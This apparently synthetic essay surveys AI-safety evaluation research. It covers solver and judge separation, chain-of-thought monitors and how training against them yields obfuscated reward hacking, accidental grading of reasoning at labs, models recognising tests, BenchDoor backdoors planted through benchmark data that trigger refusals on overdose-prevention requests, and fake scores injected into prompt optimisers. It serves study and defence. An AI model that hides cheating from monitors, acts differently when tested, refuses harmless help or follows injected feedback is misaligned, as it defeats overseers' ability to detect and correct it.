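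The human labels are never used in the reward, but they determine which version is kept, so only the three other tests can give independent evidence about that version.

### DecoEvo: one frozen model with separate goals

*DecoEvo* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2026) used one frozen model for every role, so nothing the system learned could alter the judge's weights. The system improves two written instruction documents, one for the solver on how to answer questions and one for a rubric writer on how to draw up criteria for each question.

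The solver gets detailed feedback on every criterion, and the system keeps a change to its instructions if the average score rises under the same rubrics. Using that score to choose changes for the rubric writer could reward easier criteria. DecoEvo relies on two audits instead:

- An auditor looks for requirements that the rubric omits, without seeing any answers or scores.
- An auditor compares two answers that the rubric scores almost equally. It chooses the better one before seeing the rubric, then reads the rubric and explains what it missed.

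The system accepts a change only if it improves the result of at least one audit without noticeably worsening the other. It checks this on questions that the model proposing the change has not seen.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues built a version that differs only in how it accepts changes to the rubric writer. It keeps them if they raise the solver's score. The table gives average results on five benchmarks of medical advice, writing and research questions, graded with official criteria that the system never saw:

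| System | GPT-4o | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 61.2 | 59.1 | 62.0 |
| Only the solver improves | 61.7 | 60.4 | 63.2 |
| Both improve, rubrics chosen by solver's score | 60.2 | 59.6 | 62.2 |
| Both improve, rubrics chosen by audits (DecoEvo) | 64.8 | 62.1 | 65.0 |

The two versions that improve both documents used the same model and about the same amount of computation, yet their results differ by 2.5 to 4.6 points. Choosing rubrics by the solver's score was worse than leaving the rubric writer unchanged in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and benchmark. In the GPT-4o runs on medical questions, that method's internal score ended at 89.1 out of 100, although its official score had already peaked and fallen.

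A smaller experiment held the weights fixed and changed only the information available to the auditor. When the auditor no longer had to choose between the two answers before reading the rubric, the final HealthBench score fell by a modest 1.0 to 1.3 points.

DecoEvo also shows that feedback from judge to solver can be useful. The solver received plenty of feedback from a judge that shared its weights, and it still improved on the hidden criteria. But Chen and colleagues did not try different models in different roles, so it is unclear whether an auditor with different weights would have found more omissions.

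### OpenSkill: tests from a separate session

*OPENSKILL* (Yan, Song and colleagues, 2026) separates the solver and judge roles by giving them different contexts. An agent receives a task and the environment it will work in, and must write a skill, a set of reusable instructions for such tasks. It can search documentation, code and papers. An isolated session writes software tests for the skill, based on facts from outside sources, such as the known number of rows in a public dataset.

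In each of up to three rounds, the agent gets the results of these tests, a diagnosis and suggested changes. The benchmark's own tests stay hidden until the skill is finished. VibeTraining-Bench likewise gives feedback during practice but not from the final evaluation.

On SkillsBench, which covers 11 kinds of work, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 25.5% of the tests without a skill, 43.6% with one from OpenSkill, and 34.7% with the best competing automated method. GPT-5.2 passed 25.0%, 42.1% and 33.3%, respectively. Yan and colleagues report that the tests from the isolated session covered 88.9% of what the hidden tests were meant to check.

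These gains can't be credited to the separate session alone, because none of the competing methods searched outside sources or built its own tests. OpenSkill removes the benchmark's name from its search queries, but a search about the task itself could still find a published solution.

A fresh session keeps the tests free of mistaken assumptions the agent made during its work, but not of mistaken beliefs the model learned in training. The outside facts can correct those beliefs, because a wrong row count will fail the test even if the model would have judged it plausible in both sessions.

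### SCORE: training both roles together

In *Self-Evolving Deep Research via Joint Generation and Evaluation*, Zhu, Cai and colleagues (2026) present SCORE, a system that deliberately uses one model, trained both to write research reports and to evaluate them. They found that models that write better reports also tend to evaluate them better, and they argue that training one skill should help the other. The correlation fits that argument but does not prove it, since stronger models tend to be better at many things.

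For each question, the evaluator role chooses criteria and weights, and the solver role writes eight reports. The evaluator's scores are the solver's reward. The evaluator's own reward is how closely the eight reports agree in their conclusions, which Zhu and colleagues use as a sign of stability, not of correctness. GPT-5.2, which stays outside the training loop, adjusts the choice of criteria every five steps.

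SCORE raised the overall grade by 2.5 to 5.0 points in all four tested combinations of two small models and two research programs. In one combination, the share of valid citations rose from 36% to 66%. However, a simpler method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse outputs came within 0.6 points of SCORE's overall grade in three of the four. Readability declined in every case.

The final grades are also not fully independent of the training, because GPT-5.2 both assigned them and helped select the criteria the model trained on. If GPT-5.2 overvalues some feature of a report, that bias could have affected both the criteria and the grades.

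Zhu and colleagues exposed a weakness in the evaluator's reward when they froze the solver and trained only the evaluator. The evaluator learned to choose superficial criteria that produced similar reports, and valid citations fell sharply. Training was also sensitive to the number of reports per question. The reward barely improved with three reports, and the model collapsed with ten.

SCORE therefore shows that joint training can work under outside constraints. The experiment that froze one role does not show whether two separate models with the same rewards would have done worse, because freezing a role changes what the system learns.

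### A theorem in favour of shared weights

Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* that sharing can make reward hacking harder. They trained a model to translate planning problems from English into a formal language so that a conventional planning program could solve them. The model can cheat by translating a problem into an easier one, for example by dropping part of the goal.

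One model has three roles. The writer produces a translation, the judge predicts whether the planner will solve it, and the editor repairs translations that fail. The roles share about 95% of the weights, and each also has a small set of its own.

The theorem concerns a single small change to the weights. Let J_A be the writer's expected reward and C the expected correctness of its work. The part of the reward's slope that correctness does not explain is

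g = ∇J_A − a∇C,

where ∇ denotes the slope with respect to the weights and a is a positive constant. A change Δ of length 1 yields a hacking gain of g·Δ. The largest possible gain is the length of g, which the writer gets by moving in exactly that direction. If g has d independent random components, each with standard deviation σ, its length is about σ√d.

A separate writer's P parameters can change in any direction, so its largest gain is on the order of σ√P. When weights are shared, the theorem counts only changes that don't affect the judge or editor. If all of these changes are confined to the writer's h private parameters, the largest gain is at most on the order of σ√h. In this system, h is about 1.67% of the total, so the limit is nearly eight times lower than for a separate writer of the same size.

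The result depends on counting only changes that don't affect the judge. This excludes changes that raise the writer's reward by making the judge more generous, the kind that Liu and colleagues blame for the inflation in RecurSE. Such changes could also raise the reward here, because the writer's reward includes 0.3 times the judge's prediction. They are discouraged because the judge trains on the planner's actual results and loses reward for predicting successes that don't happen. This correction comes from the planner, which shares no weights with the model. RecurSE's checker had no such correction during training.

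The theorem also assumes that every possible change to the shared part would affect the judge or the editor. If changes in k independent directions affect neither, the limit becomes σ√(h + k), and a large k removes most of the advantage. Zhang, Mao and colleagues used about 12,000 planner runs in training, far too few to test billions of directions separately.

Their experiment gives little evidence about whether a shared model or separate models are more prone to hacking. On a planning test with disguised names, the shared model solved 71% of the problems and three separate models solved none. A successful hack would have counted as a solved problem, because the planner would have accepted the easier version. The separate models' score of zero therefore means that they failed to learn the task.

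With the full system, only 6.4% of the translations that the planner solved had changed the problem, compared with 33.3% when the researchers removed the judge. This is evidence for having a judge with an outside source of correction, whether or not the judge shares the writer's weights.

### Errors that copies have in common

The best argument for different weights applies even when no information passes between solver and judge. Two copies of a model have learned from the same data and may be wrong about the same things. *Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs*, a 2026 preprint, expresses this as a limit on what a verdict can reveal. *Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) uses T for whether an answer is correct, G for the answer, S for the judge's score and Z for the blind spots that solver and judge share. If the score depends on correctness only through G and Z, then

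I(T; S | G) ≤ I(T; Z | G),

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another once the answer is known. The same limit applies to any number of verdicts from copies with those blind spots.

Suppose a solver is right 70% of the time, and a judge accepts every correct answer and 20% of the wrong ones. An accepted answer is then right 92% of the time. If three such judges make independent errors and all accept an answer, the figure rises to 99.7%. If the judges are copies that always accept the same wrong answers, the figure stays at 92%, although three acceptances look like stronger evidence than one.

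The preprint's condition no longer holds if the judge runs the code or checks an outside source. The preprint contains no new measurements, but it cites an experiment by Tsui on 14 models. On average, the models failed to correct 64.5% of their own errors, although they could correct identical errors in text from elsewhere. Inserting a prompt that began with "Wait" into the models' reasoning reduced this failure rate by 89.3%.

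Tsui's result partly supports the case for separating information instead of weights. The models had the knowledge to find these errors but often failed to use it in the context where they had made them. A fresh context may help with such errors, but it can't help with errors the model wouldn't recognise in any context.

RecurSE measures that harder problem. In one experiment, Liu and colleagues rewarded the judge for agreeing with the majority of its own attempts, sampled separately from the same model. Accuracy on the hard criteria rose from 60.8% to a peak of 65.3%, then fell to 56.5%. When most of the attempts make the same mistake, a majority vote rewards that mistake.

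Self-preference is a related bias in which a judge rates its own model's work above equally good work from others. The bias in the Red Queen Gödel Machine study was towards AI-written papers in general, and differences in the papers' quality could account for part of it. If judges do favour AI writing in general, replacing one model with another may not remove the bias.

The harm an error does in training also depends on how widely it recurs. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems. The grader was a fixed program that accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer to each problem. They kept this error rate constant and varied how many problems shared the same accepted wrong answer.

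Before training, about 13% of the rewarded answers were wrong. When each wrong answer was accepted on only one problem, training reduced this share to 2.5%, because the model learned to avoid that answer from the other 63 problems. When the same wrong answer was accepted on every problem, the share averaged 16%, and individual runs ranged from 2% to 56%. This difference disappeared when each problem had its own parameters. Some learning rates raised or lowered hacking overall, but wherever training was stable, widely accepted errors led to more hacking than isolated ones.

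A model can learn a grader's repeated mistakes even when the two share no weights, as in this experiment. Li and colleagues found that two repairs removing the same number of grading errors could lead to true accuracies up to 38 points apart. This is a toy problem, but the result suggests looking first for wrong answers that the solver gives often and the judge accepts across many tasks. A copy of the solver is poorly suited to finding these answers because it may accept them too.

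If training the solver on the judge's scores also changes the judge, information passes between them through their shared weights. If the judge is frozen, information can pass from judge to solver only through the feedback, but the shared weights still make their errors correlated. Withholding the verdicts then keeps the solver from learning what the judge rewards and widening the gap between score and quality, but it does not close the gap that existed before the first verdict.

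## Safety monitors and training rewards: when a warning signal becomes a target

A safety monitor is an evaluator that looks for signs of misbehaviour, such as cheating on a task or deceiving a user. When it raises an alarm, the developer may want to train the model to stop misbehaving. But a model can avoid alarms either by behaving better or by showing fewer signs of misbehaviour, and a reward based on alarms doesn't distinguish between the two.

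Many monitors read a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning text it writes before it answers. A model working on a coding task might write that it will change the tests instead of fixing the bug. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines *monitorability* as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that states its intention to cheat is more monitorable than one that doesn't, even if both cheat equally often.

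Suppose a monitor catches 90% of the cheating that a model plans openly in its reasoning, but only 10% of the cheating that the reasoning doesn't mention. The table shows three invented cases, each with 100 attempts:

| | Openly planned cheating | Unmentioned cheating | Expected alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38 | 2 | 34 |
| Training removes most of the cheating | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Training removes only the signs | 0 | 20 | 2 |

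The last two cases produce the same number of alarms, but the model cheats five times as often in the last one. Training can easily produce that last case. Suppose a pass adds one point, an alarm subtracts one, and cheating always passes. An openly planned cheat then earns 0.1 points on average, while an unmentioned one earns 0.9. An honest attempt that passes 40% of the time and never triggers a false alarm earns 0.4. Training therefore favours unmentioned cheating, provided the model tries it often enough for the reward to reinforce it.

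### Adding the monitor to the reward

In March 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published an experiment in which a monitor read a model's chain of thought during reinforcement learning, and the reward penalised what the monitor flagged. According to *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025), the experiment showed that this penalty can improve task performance and suppress unwanted behaviour to some degree, but can also lead to *obfuscated hacking*, in which the model keeps cheating but its reasoning no longer reveals it. The result does not show that the penalty always leads to concealment.

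The roadmap suggests that the form of concealment depends on what the monitor penalises. If the monitor penalises certain topics, the model may develop other ways of talking about them. If it penalises anything suspicious or hard to understand, the model may learn to hide its meaning in text that looks innocent.

Later work mostly confirms the risk but finds that the outcome varies. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) cites a 2025 study that controlled for accuracy and still found that training against a monitor reduced monitorability, so a change in the model's ability did not explain the loss. It also cites a 2026 study by Taufeeque and colleagues, which examined monitors that read a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while producing text). Training produced honest models in some settings and obfuscation in others, depending on how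 good the detector was, how strongly training pushed against it, and how far training could move the model from its starting point.

A low alarm rate can also be misleading even when no one has trained against the monitor. Another study cited in the same paper found that monitors trained on hacks that researchers prompted models to produce may miss the hacks that models learn through reinforcement learning.

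Keeping a monitor out of the reward does not always preserve its accuracy. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) tracked monitor accuracy during training on three tasks. On two of them, BigMath and Lean4, accuracy fell sharply even when the model trained only for success at the task. On all three, accuracy fell more when the reward included the monitor.

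The paper's remedy is an additional reward based on an estimate of

I(O; Z | X),

which measures how much the reasoning Z reveals about the output O once the prompt X is known. With the extra reward, the monitor stayed accurate, and reward hacking either disappeared or became much rarer than with the other rewards. But the estimate had risen and fallen with monitor accuracy before it was part of the reward, and afterwards the two came apart. The new measure helped as a training target but became less useful as a measure of monitorability.

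### Who may read the reasoning

Developers can let a monitor read the chain of thought while hiding it from the *graders*, the models or programs whose scores determine the reward. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI recommended this in its reinforcement learning guidelines, published on 29 September 2026. Graders should still penalise attempts to exploit the training environment, which they would have to recognise from other evidence, such as the model's actions. A separate live monitor should be able to alert staff and pause a run. The reasoning can then inform a decision to stop training without directly affecting the reward.

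Two developers have accidentally broken this kind of rule. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* disclosed that graders had seen reasoning in some training runs for released models. These included GPT-5.4 Thinking, two mini models, and the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4. OpenAI had a policy against grading reasoning and discovered the error only when it built an automated system to look for it.

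Anthropic's error was larger. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that about 8% of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview exposed the model's reasoning to the reward. The same fault affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate, earlier error had exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's episodes, concentrated near the end of training.

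Redwood Research proposes changing the reasoning in a random sample of attempts, leaving everything else alone, and checking whether the reward changes. This tests noninterference, with the reasoning as the secret input and the reward as the output. Inspecting what the grader receives in 100 random episodes would also very probably have caught the larger error, since the chance of finding at least one faulty episode is over 99.9% if 8% of episodes are faulty. That chance falls to only 1% if 0.01% are faulty, so catching the smaller error would have required automated checks on far more episodes.

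### How much harm the accidents did

OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability. Access to the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on the graders' scores, and the models' scores on its monitorability tests stayed fairly constant. It also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on this measure, but did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* largely agrees with OpenAI but explains what the evidence could miss. The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts. If the model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of those and the grader marked it down, this would affect only 15 attempts in a million (the review gives a figure ten times as high). The model could still learn to stop mentioning that wish. Its monitorability score would stay the same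 because its reasoning about ordinary mistakes would not change.

Whether such a weak signal matters depends on the amount of training. OpenAI's comparison of graders could not rule out that access to the reasoning changed 1% of the affected scores. Redwood Research guesses that the whole run may have involved ten trillion tokens. The affected 1.5% would then be 150 billion tokens, and 1% of that is 1.5 billion, possibly more than in almost any published experiment on how quickly such training makes a model harder to monitor.

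OpenAI responded with its own experiments. All but one applied pressure to more samples than the accident had affected in any released model, and they did not change the properties OpenAI measured. The review finds this convincing for those properties, such as how confident the reasoning sounds, but not for rare remarks about a model's goals. It puts the chance that the accident suppressed such remarks at perhaps 3%. Even if it did, the monitor would probably still catch a harmful action, because the model would have to reason about how to carry it out. The main loss would be early evidence that the model had bad goals.

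### Indirect routes into training

A grader that sees only final answers can still change a model's reasoning. "A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control" cites a 2026 finding that training on outputs alone can obfuscate the chain of thought, and that the effect carries over to other tasks. Redwood Research suggests that a model may not sharply separate its reasoning from its answer, so learning to look good in one affects the other. Redwood guesses that this effect has done more than the accidents to reduce what Anthropic's models reveal in their reasoning. Nobody has measured the two effects side by side.

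Reasoning can also become hard to read without any sign of concealment. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* found that R1, R1-Zero and QwQ, all trained on outcomes, often mix nonsense phrases and random words into their reasoning and then give a coherent answer. The reasoning of Claude models was more legible. A monitor may miss something in illegible text even if the model has no tendency to hide it.

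Developers sometimes train new models on the outputs of older ones. A new model could therefore learn from an older one to leave incriminating details out of its reasoning, even if the new model's own graders never see that reasoning.

Safety results can also influence training through staff, who read them and change the training in response. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a long-running model revealed failures that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, used the failures to build new tests and improve the model's alignment, and then restored limited access. Two months later, it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, from the newsletter thezvi, quotes a press report that the model had been more deceptive than its predecessor and had gone beyond what users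 authorised. OpenAI hoped to do further reinforcement learning on the same base model. These responses are sensible, but the tests that prompted them can no longer give fully independent evidence about later models.

A safety measure can become a target for a company too. In late 2026, OpenAI proposed common limits on AI capabilities. It suggested monitorability as the main criterion for going beyond the first limit, because it had found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. A developer would then need good monitorability results to pass that limit, so it would have a strong reason to choose whichever training method produces them.

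### Training away a known fault

One objection to holding back safety results is that a developer who knows about a dangerous fault should fix it. Even a perfectly preserved monitor is of little use if the model it watches keeps deceiving people. Reviewers for Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) questioned the industry's reliance on chain-of-thought monitoring because "detection is not prevention". Developers may also have other reasons to train on a model's reasoning. The 2025 roadmap mentions that they may want to make it fit to show to users and may face legal pressure to leave no incriminating text visible.

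This objection is strongest when the developer can remove the cause of the fault. If a training task rewards cheating because its tests are faulty, repairing the tests removes the reward for both open and hidden cheating. OpenAI's guidelines recommend this kind of cleaning, with both AI agents and people reviewing the training data. Penalising only the attempts that a monitor catches leaves the reward for undetected cheating in place. Discarding the attempts that a detector flags and training on the rest is milder and has also suppressed detected hacking, but it leaves the same reward in place.

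A practical compromise is to train on some measures and hold others out. For example, graders might penalise the model for altering test files, while a monitor that is not used in training checks its reasoning to see whether it still plans to cheat. The two measures should have different weaknesses, because otherwise a model that learns to evade one may evade both. Redwood Research warns that if developers select against the reward hacking they observe, they may end up with a model that cheats in ways they don't notice.

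A safety test held out from training, like a leaderboard's hidden answers, loses value if developers keep using it to decide whether to retrain. If the test misses a certain fault 20% of the time, and the misses are independent, there is a 67% chance that at least one of five versions with that fault will pass.

It matters even more what staff learn from each failure. Suppose now that each new version has a 30% chance of being free of the fault, and that versions without it always pass. A version that passes is then free of the fault with probability

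0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 68%,

whichever round it comes from. But if staff study the failed cases and adjust the training to them, the test might miss a remaining fault 60% of the time. The probability then falls to 42%. A developer can slow this decline by replacing the test after a set number of rounds, or by telling the training team only whether a version passed, although the team then has less to learn from.

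Outsiders could keep a set of held-out tests that the training team can't read. OpenAI has published some of its monitorability tests and withheld those that use private or restricted data, which hides them from other developers but not from its own staff. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let four outside organisations assess its models from within the company. One of them, Apollo Research, has a team of six and four months for the work, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The team will examine, among other things, whether training encouraged models to subvert oversight and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo's tests would be independent evidence about the current models, but not about later models that OpenAI retrained in response to the detailed results.

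### When the model recognises the test

Information can also flow the other way, from the evaluation to the model during the test. A model that can tell it is being tested may behave well only during tests. Redwood Research warns that safety training on honeypots, which are staged opportunities to misbehave, may teach a model to recognise staged situations in general.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, derives a limit on how much behaviour can differ between testing and real use. Let R be the setting (test or use), Z everything the model observes, and A what it does. Each action causes a loss between 0 and B. If Δ is the difference between the average loss in tests and in use, then

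Δ ≤ B √(2 I(Z; R)),

where I(Z; R) is the information that the model's observations contain about the setting. The argument has three steps:

1. The model learns about the setting only through Z, so its actions can't carry more information about the setting than Z does.
2. If the actions carry little information about the setting, the model must choose each action about equally often in tests and in use. The distance between the two sets of probabilities is at most √(2 I(Z; R)).
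3. The average losses can therefore differ by at most B times that distance.

If the model can't distinguish the settings at all, I(Z; R) is zero and so is the difference. To see how quickly the limit weakens, suppose that tests and real use are equally common, and that the model's only clue is a yes/no signal that is equally reliable in both:

| How often the clue is right | I(Z; R), in nats | Limit on the difference |
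|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 55% | 0.005 | 10% of B |
| 60% | 0.020 | 20% of B |
| 75% | 0.131 | 51% of B |
| 90% | 0.368 | 86% of B |
| 95% | 0.495 | 99% of B |

At 0.5 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits of information), the limit reaches B and rules nothing out. Weak clues also add up over a long task. If a model sees 25 independent clues that are each right 60% of the time, a majority vote among them is right about 85% of the time.

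The result is an upper limit, so a model that always recognises tests may still behave the same everywhere. The last step also requires the same action to cause the same loss in both settings, but the paper's definitions allow the loss to differ. Deleting a file may be harmless in a sandbox but harmful on a customer's computer, so the average losses can differ even if the model behaves identically.

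Nobody can calculate I(Z; R) exactly for long conversations, so Santos-Grueiro used a *probe*, a small classifier that tries to read the setting from the model's internal activations. Training penalised the model when the probe succeeded, and gradually increased the penalty. The experiments covered two small open models and three behaviours that depended on a cue in the prompt:

| Behaviour and cue | Qwen, 7 billion parameters | Llama, 8 billion parameters |
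|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with a false claim for a flat-Earther | Stopped only near the highest penalty | Stopped, then returned at higher penalties |
| Writing insecure code in a certain year | Never stopped | Stopped, then returned |
| Revealing a secret in debug mode | Stopped at a high penalty | Stopped, returned and stopped again |

The probe is a monitor that the model is trained to defeat, so its failure is weak evidence that the model has lost the information. In the flat-Earth case, the probe's accuracy for Qwen fell to chance at about half the highest penalty, but the model kept agreeing with the false claim until the penalty had almost doubled. These demonstrations are small and measure each behaviour on a single fixed prompt. The cues were also only a stand-in for the difference between testing and real use.

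Other evidence also suggests that current models notice real tests. Santos-Grueiro cites work by Needham and colleagues in which leading models distinguished evaluations from real use at rates well above chance. OpenAI found that o3 and newer models reasoned more about how a task was graded or supervised as they underwent more reinforcement learning for capabilities. This happened in safety tests, capability tests and games, so training meant only to make models more capable can also make them more aware of evaluation. OpenAI considers its models' reasoning generally easy to monitor today, but warns that models could appear safer than they are if they can change their reasoning when they know someone is monitoring it.

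OpenAI's September guidelines recommend tracking whether models recognise tests and setting thresholds that block further progress when they do so too often. If a developer responds by penalising remarks about being tested, models may stop making them but still recognise the tests. Making the tests resemble real use instead lowers the mutual information I(Z; R). Santos-Grueiro cites a method that rewrites benchmark questions to look more like ordinary requests, and models' behaviour shifted systematically on the rewritten questions.

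## Benchmarks as a route for attacks on model safety

In the earlier cases, a developer or an agent adapted to a test for its own benefit. An outsider who knows that developers train on whatever raises a benchmark score can exploit this by offering them data that raises the score but also makes the model less safe.

Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested such an attack, BenchDoor, in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*. It plants a *backdoor* in a model, a behaviour that appears only when an input has a feature the attacker chose (the *trigger*). On other inputs the model behaves normally, so ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal the backdoor.

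Earlier backdoor attacks tried to leave a model's normal performance unchanged. This helps to hide the attack but gives a developer no reason to use the attacker's data. BenchDoor therefore has two conditions for success. Let M be the model before training on the attacker's data and M′ the model afterwards. The attack succeeds if

Score(M′, B) > Score(M, B) and ASR(M′, T) is high.

B is the published benchmark, and T is a set of new inputs that contain the trigger. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of those inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. The developer sees only the benchmark scores. Developers routinely train on a benchmark's official training set or on other datasets advertised as improving a score. A measured gain is the evidence they would normally want before adopting such a dataset.

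### Who controls the data

The attacker may be the benchmark's creator or an unrelated supplier of training data. Wu and colleagues distinguish five scenarios by what the attacker controls and what the developer trains on. They tested each with two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma 3 4B, on three tasks: MMLU's multiple-choice questions, judging the sentiment of tweets, and answering harmless questions on sensitive subjects. This makes 30 configurations, and the table gives the range over the six in each scenario:

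| Attacker controls | Developer trains on | Benchmark gain, in points | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | That training data | 2.3–37.3 | 91.7–100% |
| Test data | The test items | 19.4–53.2 | 87.3–100% |
| Test data | Rewritten test items | 19.2–42.8 | 94.3–100% |
| Test data | Rewritten items, without those most similar to the test | 17.5–42.1 | 90.3–100% |
| Both | The training data only | 14.8–46.8 | 82.3–100% |

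The benchmark score rose in all 30 configurations, and attack success ranged from 82.33% to 100%. The attacker's examples made up 2% to 10% of the data, depending on the task.

In the three scenarios where the attacker controls only the test data, the attack works only if the developer misuses the test. This is ordinary contamination, as with SWE-bench, except that the test items can also plant a backdoor in the model. Having a language model rewrite the items did not remove the backdoor, and neither did filtering out rewrites that were too similar to the originals. After both steps, the attack success rate was still at least 90.33%. The filter also did little to prevent contamination, which was its purpose. On MMLU, the Qwen model scored 58.5% before training, 93.9% after training on rewritten items and 93.4% after training on filtered ones.

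Some of these gains are also misleading because, on MMLU and the sentiment task, an attacker who controls the test can put the planted answers in its answer key, so a model gets credit for learning the backdoor. The gain is good evidence of better performance only when the attacker leaves the test unchanged. In that scenario, it was about 2 to 4 points on MMLU and 17 to 21 on the sentiment task. The largest gains might also deter a careful developer, because a score of 99.8% on MMLU from a model with 4 billion parameters, which Gemma reached in some configurations, looks more like contamination than real improvement.

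### Refusing people who need help

The questions on sensitive subjects come from FalseReject, a benchmark of *over-refusal*, which occurs when a model declines a harmless request because it sounds dangerous. Here the planted behaviour was a refusal, triggered by a harmless request about preventing or recovering from self-harm, or about reducing the dangers of drug use and overdose.

When the attacker controlled only the training data, Gemma's benchmark score rose from 50.2% to 86.6%, meaning it refused far fewer harmless requests. But it refused 99.7% of new requests on the two subjects the attacker had planted. A developer who used this data to reduce over-refusal would have seen the problem nearly disappear, while the model refused to tell people how to prevent an overdose. The attacker had not tampered with the benchmark, but it had no questions on those subjects, so adding more questions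 of the same kind would not have exposed the backdoor.

The attack may not have caused all of these refusals. The models already refused many harmless requests before training on the attacker's data, and the main results report the refusal rate on the planted subjects only after that training. A model trained on the same dataset without the planted examples would be a better comparison.

### What score-only access prevents

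If the benchmark's operator keeps the test items secret and returns only scores, the developer can't train on the items or on rewritten versions of them. This rules out all three scenarios where the attacker controls only the test data. The other two remain possible because the backdoor is in the training data.

If the attacker supplies both the training data and the test, a developer can keep the two strictly apart, as good practice requires, and still be misled. The attacker builds the same shortcut into both, so training raises the score without making the model better at the task. Sealing the test may even help the attacker, because the developer can't read the questions and notice the shortcut. A benchmark from an unrelated organisation would probably show a much smaller gain, which would be a useful warning, but it would not reveal the backdoor unless some of its questions happened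 to contain the trigger.

The developer therefore also has to check the training data. Wu and colleagues tried two existing filters, one that flags unusual text and one that flags examples to whose answers the model still assigns low probability after some training. With false alarms limited to 5%, the first filter caught 2.8% of the planted examples on MMLU and none on the other tasks. The second filter did even worse, because the model had learned the planted answers more thoroughly than the clean ones. On the sentiment task and FalseReject, it ranked almost every planted example as less suspicious than every clean one.

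A defender can use an error this consistent. In this experiment, reversing the second filter so that it flags the answers the model has learned best would have separated the planted examples from the clean ones almost perfectly. Wu and colleagues suggest this reversal but did not test it against an attacker who expects it.

### How far the results generalise

The experiments used models with 3 to 4 billion parameters and trained each configuration once. A large developer combines data from many sources and trains in several stages, so the planted examples would be a much smaller share of the total, and later training might weaken their effect. The study does not measure either possibility. It also uses a higher score as a proxy for a developer's decision to adopt the data, though that decision also depends on the supplier's reputation and the company's rules.

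The training method also seems to matter. In a separate experiment, Wu and colleagues used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Benchmark scores still rose, but attack success reached only 30% for one model and 7% for another. Both models learned to favour the planted answer in almost all the training pairs, but seldom produced such answers to new prompts. This experiment used different models and a different task, so it does not isolate the effect of the method, but it suggests that the main results may not apply to every kind of training.

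An attacker can use a benchmark to compromise an agent without changing the model's weights. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Roesner and Kohno (2026) found that poisoned benchmarks could lead self-modifying agents with fixed weights to write insecure code. The effect often persisted after further rounds on clean benchmarks, although the attack's success depended on the agent and the model.

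### False scores for a prompt optimiser

Wu and colleagues leave open whether an attacker could plant a backdoor through scores alone. In their study of prompt optimisers, *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) had already found that false scores can do less targeted damage. They considered attackers who can't change the model or the optimiser but can submit requests and, in some cases, tamper with the scores.

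In their main experiments, GPT-4.1 both answered requests and rewrote its own standing instructions. It went through 50 rounds of ten requests each, with a score for every answer and the goal of becoming more helpful. All the requests came from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful ones. Zhao and colleagues then measured how often the model complied with 300 other harmful requests. Because a developer might stop after any round, they report the highest rate reached in any of them:

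| Scores the optimiser saw | Highest compliance | Change from the start, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine helpfulness scores | 5% | −2 |
| Genuine correctness scores | 27% | +18 |
| Harmfulness scores in place of helpfulness scores | 54% | +48 |
| Genuine correctness scores, plus fake scores in the requests | 56% | +48 |
| Genuine helpfulness scores, plus fake scores in the requests | 30% | +23 |
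| The same, with the proposed defence | 15% | +7 |

Harmful requests alone did not make the instructions less safe. With genuine helpfulness scores, the optimiser's instructions prioritised safety right after the first batch. Replacing the helpfulness score with a correctness score, which a developer could do for good reasons, raised compliance by 18 points without any false feedback, so the helpfulness score apparently also rewards harmlessness.

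An attacker who controlled the scoring service could do far more damage by reporting how harmful each answer was. The optimiser still had instructions to increase helpfulness, but a single number per answer was enough to mislead it. In the most harmful cases, it wrote instructions for the model to ignore its safety rules. A second optimiser, which works quite differently, produced a rise of 45 points.

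An attacker without access to the scoring service can write text that looks like a score into the requests. If the optimiser treats this text as genuine feedback, it may favour harmful answers as high-scoring. The attack worked best when the genuine scores measured correctness, with compliance peaking at 56%, slightly higher than when the attacker controlled the scoring service. With genuine helpfulness scores, the attack still raised compliance by 10 points when only a tenth of the requests came from HarmBench and most of the others were harmless.

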